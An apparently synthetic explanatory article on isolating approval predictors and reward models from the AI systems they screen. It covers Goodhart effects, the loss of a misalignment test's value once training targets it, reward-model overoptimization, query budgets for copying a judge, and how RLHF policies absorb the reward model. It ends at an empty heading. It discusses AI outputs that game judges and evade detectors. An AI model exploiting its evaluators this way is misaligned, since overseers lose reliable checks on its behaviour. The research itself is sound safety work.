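# Keeping approval predictors separate from the AI systems they screen

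## What an approval predictor is and why some want it kept apart

An approval predictor is a machine-learning model that forecasts whether people would approve of something, such as a chatbot's answer, a plan, an engineering design, or an entire new AI system. Developers use these models when they have far more material to judge than people to judge it, because a forecast is faster and less expensive than asking people. Some researchers want to keep the predictor separate from the AI systems whose work it evaluates. They fear that a system in close contact with the predictor will learn to satisfy it without getting better at the work.

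A company might use AI services to do most of its development. Suppose a hospital asks it for a system to schedule operating theatres. One service turns the request into a specification, another proposes several thousand designs, and a third simulates them. An approval predictor then uses a description of each design to estimate whether surgeons, patients and regulators would accept it, and discards all but a handful. Engineers review the remaining designs and put one into service, and what they learn from its use shapes the next round of designs.

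Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, described a roughly similar pipeline for engineering design. Its core is a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints, including unwritten constraints. Designs that pass a further AI-supported screening may go into use. A similar, earlier process produces the design services themselves, so what is being judged can be a bridge or another AI.

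A *candidate* is anything the predictor screens. The *screened system* is the AI system that produced the candidate, or that would go into service if the candidate passed. The *pass rate* is the share of candidates that the predictor lets through.

Developers can also use the predictor's score to train a model. In that role the predictor is called a *reward model*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy is a probability distribution over outputs, and training shifts it toward outputs that score well. Some training methods also use the predictor's *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to a model's input or weights would raise the score fastest.

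Information comes in *bits*, one bit being the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the new distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The answer is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. For example, suppose that in plain screening the predictor passes one candidate in eight and always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, and the developer keeps drawing candidates until one passes. Every candidate that can pass becomes eight times as probable, and all the others have probability zero. The average log ratio is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In general, screening at a pass rate of *p* moves the distribution by log₂(1/*p*) bits.

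### Drexler's proposal

Drexler proposed thinking about AI as a large collection of task-specific systems, including approval predictors and services that develop new services. He was arguing against a picture, then common in discussions of AI risk, of a single superintelligent agent pursuing its own goals. In his view, a predictive model could help solve safety problems that agents create without itself being an agent with plans.

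Drexler credited the central idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had observed that nearly everything written concerns people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, court records and works of moral philosophy describe millions of person-years of real and imagined conduct and people's reactions to it. A model could learn from them what people tend to accept and what they object to. Drexler proposed adding a public contest in which participants try to fool the model with difficult cases, so that developers can train it on its mistakes.

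He had two main uses in mind. The predictor can supply a prior, a default assumption about what people want when the client's instructions don't cover something, so that a design includes standard useful features without anyone asking for them. It can also supply constraints, ruling out options whose foreseeable side effects people would reject. When the model predicts that people would care about an issue but not which side they would take, that can prompt a question to a human.

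Drexler notes that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event. Given a plan's intended consequences, an approval predictor can flag a perverse or misguided plan, but it will miss consequences that nobody foresaw. He also thought that the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

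His introduction makes the case for separation in one sentence, saying that keeping development apart from application can "insulate such models from perverse feedback loops involving self-modification". Engineers train and revise systems during development, and the finished systems do their jobs during application. If the predictor changes only during development, a service in use cannot edit the model that judges it, and the predictor does not retrain itself on cases that the same service produced.

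Keeping the predictor separate closes the fast feedback loop but leaves a slower one open. In Drexler's pipeline, designs that pass the screen go into use, and the experience of using them informs later designs. If engineers keep building on whatever passed, their designs can drift over many rounds toward whatever the predictor approves, including what it approves by mistake, even though no service had access to it. Drexler did see a related danger in people's own judgement, that systems that give people what they think they want can still turn out badly, and that competition for market share can favour seductive products over good ones.

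### The independent audit

Also in early 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned about the whole family of methods that includes approval predictors. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) used the term "human model" for any model that an AI system learns from human values, approval or behaviour. They distinguished what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving of what looks good with limited information and time. Their example of a human model was a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes/no approval of described outcomes, which is an approval predictor, though they did not call it one.

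Even a perfectly accurate predictor would not remove their worry, because it would predict only approval, and people approve of bad things that look good. The general principle is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks quality well tends to stop doing so once somebody optimizes for it.

They asked the reader to imagine an advanced AI system whose operators want it to design a new city's mass transit system. The operators aren't certain the system is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data from a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities to see whether it copes. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Should the operators go ahead with the real city?

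Kumar and Garrabrant answered that it depends heavily on whether the system has a model of people. If it knows about transit but nothing about its examiners, a design that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good design, since the system had no way to aim at looking good. If it also models human judgement, its designs will suit the city in some respects and the examiners in others. The examiners cannot easily tell these apart, because they can only use their own judgement, which the system has modelled. The operators want an *independent audit*, but human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, meaning the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to an exam, in which a student's mark reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but skill at passing exams if the student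 studied past papers.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. A generator that has no information about human judgement produces 100,000 designs, of which 1% are good and 0.01% are bad but happen to convince people. The screen passes 90% of the good designs, all of the convincing bad ones and nothing else. A generator that models approval then replaces the first. It makes no more good designs, but 5% of its output is bad and convincing.

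| | Generator blind to approval | Generator that models approval |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Convincing bad designs made | 10 | 5,000 |
| Good designs passed | 900 | 900 |
| Convincing bad designs passed | 10 | 5,000 |
| Bad share of what passes | about 1% | about 85% |

The screen is the same in both columns, but the odds that a surviving design is bad have risen 500-fold, a loss of about nine bits of evidence. To get back to 1%, the screen would have to catch 499 of every 500 convincing bad designs, which by assumption it cannot distinguish from good ones.

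Meanwhile, the pass rate climbs from 0.91% to 5.9%, which a manager would probably take for progress. By the formula above, the screen moves the distribution by 6.8 bits in the first case and only 4.1 in the second. In the second case the screen selects less but lets through far more harm, because the generator did the damaging selection before any design reached the screen.

### Searching against a judge and failing an inspection

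Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that the operators' audit would be imperfect even without human models. If the sandbox turns up a flawed design, the operators reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many versions, this process favours systems whose flaws the audit misses. They called this *outer-loop* optimization and judged it weaker than the *in-loop* kind, in which the system itself searches for outputs that do well under its model of people. A team might repeat the outer loop a few dozen times in a project, while a search inside the system could repeat the inner one millions of times.

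Their argument was about frequency, but they gave no figures. A March 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives figures for a closely related problem. In its example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one that does what its makers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

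In the first version, the developer tests each model only at the end of training, throws away any model that fails and starts again with another idea from the list. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned. Nine from each group pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. At a pass rate of 18%, the developer needs between five and six full training runs, on average, to get a model that passes.

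In the second version, the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the objective that training minimizes. The post assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is a misaligned model with similar weights that passes. Training will probably shift a failing model's weights just enough to pass, leaving it misaligned. The test then no longer detects the misalignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays near the original 10%.

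The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that the 10% is an intuition about how training behaves. The post supports the intuition with a story in which Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it very likely speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the prize and the sentence, and the first person to walk past gets the translation from ChatGPT, without needing to speak French.

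Real developers fall somewhere between Alice and Bob. They use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so some of the test's content leaks into later candidates even when no training run optimizes for it. The figures also depend on a decent test and a decent supply of aligned models. If 1% of models are aligned, and those are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. And if the training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, trying another one from the list improves the odds less than the figures imply.

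A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputed the clean division between the two uses on the grounds that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment to some degree. On this view, some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, and what a developer leaves out of training determines how well the developer can measure alignment afterwards. That seems right, and it weakens any rule that a good test must never be used in training. It doesn't change the arithmetic of the first version, in which a verdict keeps its value as evidence if it only discards candidates, and loses that value to the extent that earlier verdicts shape later candidates.

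Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a bug in a system that encodes human preferences could do more damage than a bug in one that solves puzzles, and that a system that understands people well would need little change to manipulate them. Another of their concerns was what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be able to suffer.

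### How much a useful system has to know about people

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, accepted much of this reasoning but rejected the programme. He argued that an AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, that people want only a few of them, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the remaining possibilities. A general preference for low-impact plans supplies a few bits. Picking out the behaviour that people would really value takes a great many, and a system with all of those bits has a very good model of people, whether or not anyone set out to give it one. A system without them is limited in how useful it can be. Developers who accept that limit will lose ground to developers who do not, unless the world coordinates or a single project is far enough ahead to absorb the loss.

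The objection applies to the invented table, in which a generator with a model of approval makes no more good designs than one without. That is hard to believe for a transit system, since knowing how people travel and what they put up with is a large part of designing one. If 10% of the second generator's designs are good and 5% are still bad but convincing, the screen passes 9,000 good designs and 5,000 bad ones, and the bad share falls from 85% to 36%. That is still far too high for anyone building a railway, but getting the blind generator's bad share of 1% now means giving up nine-tenths of the good designs.

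Kumar and Garrabrant had anticipated part of this. They listed the usefulness of human models as one difficulty of doing without them, and they pointed out that even puzzles reflect the people who set them. Another critic went further, arguing that human purposes shaped the concepts people use to describe the world, so perhaps nothing short of quantum field theory is free of human content. Defenders of the essay replied that the goal is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation of the operators, rather than to achieve independence from humans for its own sake. They considered any definition of "human-independent" that excludes everything except fundamental physics to be faulty.

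Garrabrant later clarified that he saw a risk of a system with a model of people slipping into manipulating them, but was mainly concerned about oversight. Overseers inspecting a system might one day be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, yet have no hope of telling a legitimate use of a human model from a manipulative one. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it makes sense to steer AI toward tasks such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

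In practice, the way developers now build AI has settled part of the dispute. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that developers usually first train a model on enormous datasets to imitate patterns in human language, reasoning and behaviour, then use feedback and reward signals to push it toward outputs that seem more helpful. A generator built this way has learned a great deal about people before anyone asks it to design anything, so almost nobody is building the kind of machine described in the left-hand column of the table.

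### Isolation as a compromise

Kumar and Garrabrant thought designers should probably decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. Isolating the approval predictor is an attempt to avoid that choice. Developers give the predictor as rich a model of human judgement as they can. The systems it screens may know a lot about people in general, but the developers try to keep them from learning about this particular judge.

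How much separation helps depends on why the predictor passes something people don't want. People may approve of something they would reject on reflection, or the predictor may misjudge what people would approve. The predictor's misjudgments are specific to one model and its training history, so a screened system that learns nothing about that model has little chance of targeting them, unless its own training left it with the same blind spots. But a system trained on human writing can work out for itself what kinds of design people accept too readily, and a predictor that forecasts human approval accurately will pass those designs even if the two are kept completely separate.

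Designers have proposed four measures for building the wall:

- One-way information flow lets candidates travel to the predictor and stops scores, explanations and other traces of its judgement from travelling back to the screened system.
- Limits on queries set a *query budget*, a cap on how many verdicts or scores anyone may obtain from the predictor.
- Withheld gradients leave a training process with the predictor's scores and deny it the directions in which those scores would rise fastest.
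- Separately built models give the predictor a different origin from the systems it screens, with other training data or another *base model* (the pretrained model from which developers fine-tune a more specialised one), so that the two are less likely to share mistakes.

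## Language models trained on a reward model whose gradient they never receive

The usual way of training chatbots on human approval doesn't pass the reward model's gradient to the policy, and policies trained this way still learn to exploit their reward models. So withholding the gradient may not be the harshest of the four measures, even though nearly all modern machine learning uses gradients.

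The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that they have fine-tuned on good example answers. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model *r* to those choices, usually on the assumption that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

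1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal scores split people evenly, and a one-point lead means 73% prefer the higher-scoring answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the last stage as a loop in which the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights.

### Why a score is enough

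Text comes in discrete units, so developers can't change a word slightly to see whether the score rises. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, this means developers cannot simply differentiate the RLHF objective and usually use reinforcement learning instead.

The way round the problem takes three lines of algebra. Fix a prompt and write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces output y. The average score is

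E[r(y)] = Σ π(y) r(y)

The policy's weights affect π but not r, so the gradient of the average score with respect to those weights is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). By the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ln π(y). Substituting gives

∇E[r(y)] = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ln π(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled output, ∇ln π(y) is the change in weights that would make that output more likely, and the developer computes it from the policy alone. The reward model supplies only a single number for each output, and its derivative doesn't appear in the expression, so a lookup table or a human clerk could supply the number instead.

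Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight, θ, and answers "yes" with probability s = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The slope of the average reward with respect to θ is s(1 − s), which is 0.16 when s is 0.2. Estimating the slope from sampled answers gives the same result on average. The estimate is 1 − s, or 0.8, when the policy says "yes", which happens one time in five, and zero otherwise, so the average is 0.16.

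The individual estimates are noisy. In this example they were 0.8 and 0, never 0.16. Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a typical score from each reward, which leaves the average estimate unchanged. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the training software compares each answer's score with the group's average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, also limits how much the policy can change in one step. Neither algorithm needs the reward model's gradient.

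A rule against giving the policy's trainers the reward model's gradient would therefore change nothing in ordinary RLHF. Where they could otherwise use that gradient, the rule would slow training but not change the result it moves toward, because the sampled estimates average out to the true gradient of the expected score.

### Doing without the policy's gradient too

In *best-of-n*, the policy writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model ranks first. This changes no weights, so it works on models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) gives that as a reason for the growing interest in such methods, and notes that best-of-n is vulnerable to reward hacking, where outputs score well without being good.

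How far does picking the best of *n* move the distribution of outputs? If no two outputs tie, rank all possible outputs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by score. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of *n* draws lands at rank *u* with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the new distribution. Since the average of ln *u* under that distribution is −1/n, the result is

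KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, which is 8.5 bits. Raising n to 60,000 brings it only to 10 nats, because each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many queries. A query budget therefore limits best-of-n well, provided nobody uses the results to train the model.

Evolution strategies do train the model, but without calculating a gradient for either the policy or the reward model. The developer makes N copies of the policy, adds small random noise εᵢ to every weight of copy i, and scores the answers that each copy gives. The original weights θ then move toward the noise that scored well:

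θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here η sets the step size and Zᵢ is copy i's score, in standard deviations above or below the average score. The reasoning is the same as for the policy gradient, except that the randomness is in the weights instead of the words. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) sets out the identity behind it. With noise of size σ, the gradient of the average score over noisy copies is E[ε · r(θ + σε)]/σ, which again uses only scores from the reward model.

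In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using just 30 noisy copies per round. Researchers had long assumed that this kind of search wouldn't work for large models, since random noise in a space of several billion dimensions almost never points in a useful direction. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 10% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run.

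Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to the original, while evolution strategies did not, even without the penalty. The lack of a reward gradient doesn't explain the difference, because both methods received only scores from the reward. Qiu and colleagues suggested that a hacked solution is usually fragile, so the noisy copies around it score badly. However, their rewards were programmed rules for correctness and length, and a learned approval model offers many more ways to cheat.

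Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disputed the claimed advantage of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the same implementation on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Most gaps were about three or four points, but on Countdown the Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for evolution strategies on that model and at most 14.5% for GRPO. The two groups nearly agree about evolution strategies on this test, and they disagree mostly about how well GRPO works when set up properly.

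*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. After 100 rounds with 30 noisy copies of the model in each, evolution strategies had raised Countdown accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, about level with GRPO's 74.5%. The reward side supplied 3,000 numbers, one for each copy. When the model was trained on four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies moved its weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies but rose slightly under GRPO. The paper explains the extra movement as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have little effect on the reward, so training doesn't correct the weights when noise moves them in those directions.

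Evolution strategies are mainly useful for problems where no gradient exists. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them for a reward that compares a model's answer with its separate statement about that answer. They can also train a model on an approval predictor's scores when nothing else about the predictor is accessible.

### How far the score can be pushed

This matters mainly because high scores don't always mean good outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the classic measurement of overoptimization, the point in training or selection past which a higher predicted score comes with lower true quality.

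Measuring true quality with people would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against a proxy by best-of-n or PPO and checked the results with the gold model.

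One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 attempts, and the gold model scored that answer at 0.48. From 100 attempts, the proxy picked a remark about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy's score nearly quadrupled, while the gold score dropped to −0.34. From 30,000 attempts, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

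With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, measured in nats, the fitted gold scores were

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. The score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, a − b·ln d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance.

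With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The whole gain is gone at d = 5, or 25 nats, but getting there would take roughly 200 billion samples per prompt, which is impractical for almost anyone. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

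"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on runs with up to 1,000 samples, and the formula was then a good predictor of results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. KL divergence also grows at very different rates under the two methods, so a given number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both. Evolution strategies are even harder to compare this way, since much of their drift is unrelated to the reward.

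Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to policies reaching outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that held for every answer it saw, and a policy might then write answers far longer than those. Simple random error in the proxy would not cause the fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then true quality still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

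Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for policies that can. Their set-up also measures only the proxy's errors in predicting the gold model's scores, so it leaves out cases where people approve of something bad, which were Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry.

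### Stopping early, combining judges and retraining them

The obvious remedy is to stop training when the gold score peaks. Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy, and Gao and colleagues found that in their runs it worked much like stopping sooner. The gold score at any given KL distance was the same with or without the penalty, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. To stop at the peak, developers need to know roughly where it is, and they cannot tell from the proxy score because it keeps climbing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends checking the final system against human judgments held back from training.

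Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for setting the distance in advance, under which it grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A developer who goes from a thousand comparisons to a million can allow about twice the KL divergence. The rule gives only the rate of growth, so the developer still has to find the starting value by experiment. Stopping early also leaves the proxy itself unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that reducing optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward and that reshaping the reward fails under very aggressive optimization, and it recommends doing both.

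Another group of remedies improves the reward model. In an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models and uses, for example, their average or lowest score, so that a bad output has to get a high score from all of them. The developer can also average the weights of several reward models into a single model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists this among several merging and uncertainty-based methods. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), ensembles and weight averaging make reward models more robust on unfamiliar material but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues had already stated in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble catches an error when its members disagree about it, but members trained on the same comparisons can all learn to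 favor long answers.

Developers can also retrain the reward model as the policy changes, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* describes as a recurring part of newer training methods. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply. Suppose the policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each stage. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances simply add up, each stage gains (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), and the total is

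R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Retraining adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. By the same calculation as before, the peak moves *k* times as far out and becomes *k* times as high. Gao and colleagues had not tested this formula, and they said it must fail beyond some number of stages. The formula leaves *a* unchanged, so retraining does not reduce the ordinary noise in each reward model.

Retraining also makes the predictor less isolated. Each new reward model learns from judgments of the policy's latest outputs, so the system being screened influences the training data of the model that screens it. Drexler wanted to separate development from application partly to avoid such a loop, but the remedy here depends on it.

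### How many answers it takes to copy a judge

The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment can represent an approval predictor with restricted access. An outsider can submit pairs of answers and learn which one the predictor prefers, but can't see its scores, weights or gradients. The outsider trains a proxy on those preferences, then optimizes against the proxy as much as they like. Under this reading, varying the size of the proxy's training set measures how well a limit on the number of queries works.

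Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on this task, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss only to 0.686. Four passes through the same data reduced it to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and improved the gold score considerably. The proxies lacked information from the gold model, which more training on the same answers could not supply. Above about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

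A budget of 2,000 queries would have protected the gold model in that experiment, but it is not a safe number in general. Gao and colleagues found that larger models had much the same threshold, but noted that this contradicted some of their internal results and might be an artefact of the set-up. At one bit per verdict, 2,000 queries also reveal only 250 bytes, about the length of two sentences. An outsider who already has a good model of human taste would presumably need fewer verdicts, since they would only have to learn where this predictor differs from that model.

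Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has *M* comparisons and may move the policy by at most *K* nats. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

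where *p* is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The two terms have separate explanations. Moving a distribution by *K* nats cannot raise the average of a bell-shaped quantity by more than σ√(2K), which is why Gao and colleagues' curves start out roughly in proportion to *d*. The other term comes from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, the data contain nothing about any others, and the best of 2*M* draws from a bell curve lies no more than about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

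The formula suggests that even a drastic cut in the query budget lowers the maximum gain only modestly. With *p* = 1 and a large *K*, a million comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations in the gold model's score, and a thousand allow at most 3.9. The budget falls by 99.9%, but the maximum gain falls by only 28%.

To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them by best-of-n, with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score followed √(ln M) closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels were exact. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the curve kept its shape, with R² around 0.95 to 0.96. Adding noise to a predictor's verdicts would therefore probably delay copying but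 do little else to protect the predictor.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than those figures suggest, because plain ln M fits the smallest proxy about as well as its square root. A model supplied all the labels, and the experiments selected or reweighted outputs without training a policy. The bound also assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance. It therefore doesn't cover the person most likely to come up against a query budget, a determined outsider who would use each verdict to decide what to ask next. Aouad and colleagues left that case for future work.

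### What the trained policy contains

An outsider has to set out to build a copy of the predictor. RLHF builds one inside the policy as a matter of course. In the usual objective, the developer chooses π to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the policy before training and β sets how strongly the developer penalizes drift. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain. The value of adding a little probability to output y is r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives

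π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each output by a factor that depends on its reward and nothing else. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the output, so it drops out when two answers to the same prompt are compared:

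r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β [ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made one answer eight times as likely as before and another half as likely. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by ln 16, and multiplying by β gives a reward difference of ln 4, about 1.39. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a prediction that 80% of people would prefer the first answer. Anyone who knows β and the policy's probabilities before and after training can calculate this for any pair of answers without access to the reward model.

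The recovery is exact only at the optimum, which real training doesn't reach, and it is impractical for outputs so rare that their probabilities are hard to measure. With no KL penalty, as in most of Gao and colleagues' runs, the formula doesn't apply, and a fully optimized policy would produce only its top-scoring answer and reveal little about the rest. But even a rough copy of the reward model is a serious leak, because the separation was meant to keep information about the reward model out of the system it screens. Best-of-n, by contrast, leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the policy retains nothing of the reward model after selection unless a developer then trains it on the winning answers.

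Rafailov and colleagues used the equation to eliminate the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, substitutes the right-hand side for *r* in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on people's choices. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as substantially less complex, since it requires neither training a reward model nor running reinforcement learning. But the policy is then also the approval predictor, so the two can't be kept separate. Overoptimization still occurs with such methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and Aouad and colleagues report the same rise and fall in quality.

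After RLHF, the reward model is a poor test of whether to release the policy, for the same reason that a misalignment test loses its value once developers train against it. A second predictor that wasn't used in training is a better screen, but it is less of an improvement if it learned from the same human comparisons as the reward model, because RLHF has already fitted the policy to much of what the predictor learned.

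## Image generators trained with and without the preference predictor's gradient

The effect of training with a predictor's gradient is easier to study in image generators than in language models. Text comes in discrete units, which makes the gradient awkward to use, but pixel values vary continuously, so a developer can calculate how the score would respond to a slight change in every pixel. Since 2023, researchers have trained similar image generators on the same predictors of human taste, some with the gradient and some without it.

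Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time, often in 50 steps, until a picture remains. At each step, a neural network uses the noisy image and the user's prompt to predict a slightly cleaner image. Many samplers then add a little fresh noise, so the next image is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction.

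The approval predictors in this section score images. The LAION aesthetic predictor learned from 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, and most of the highest-rated images were artworks. It scores the image alone. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) also uses the prompt, and learned from 798,090 human choices between pairs of images. PickScore learned from similar choices by users of a web app.

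### Training on the final score

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. It treats each denoising step as a decision. The policy sees the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image *xₜ*, and its action is the next image, *xₜ₋₁*. Only the finished image, *x₀*, gets a score. The gradient of the average score is then

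∇E[r(x₀)] = E[r(x₀) · Σ ∇ln p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)]

This is the identity used for language models, with denoising steps in place of words. Because each step draws from a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, its term in the sum is simple:

∇ln p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = ∇μ · (xₜ₋₁ − μ) / σ²

The difference xₜ₋₁ − μ is the random noise the sampler added at that step. Training shifts the network's predictions toward that noise if the finished image scores above average for its prompt, and away from it if the image scores below average. The predictor supplies one score for all 50 steps.

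### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

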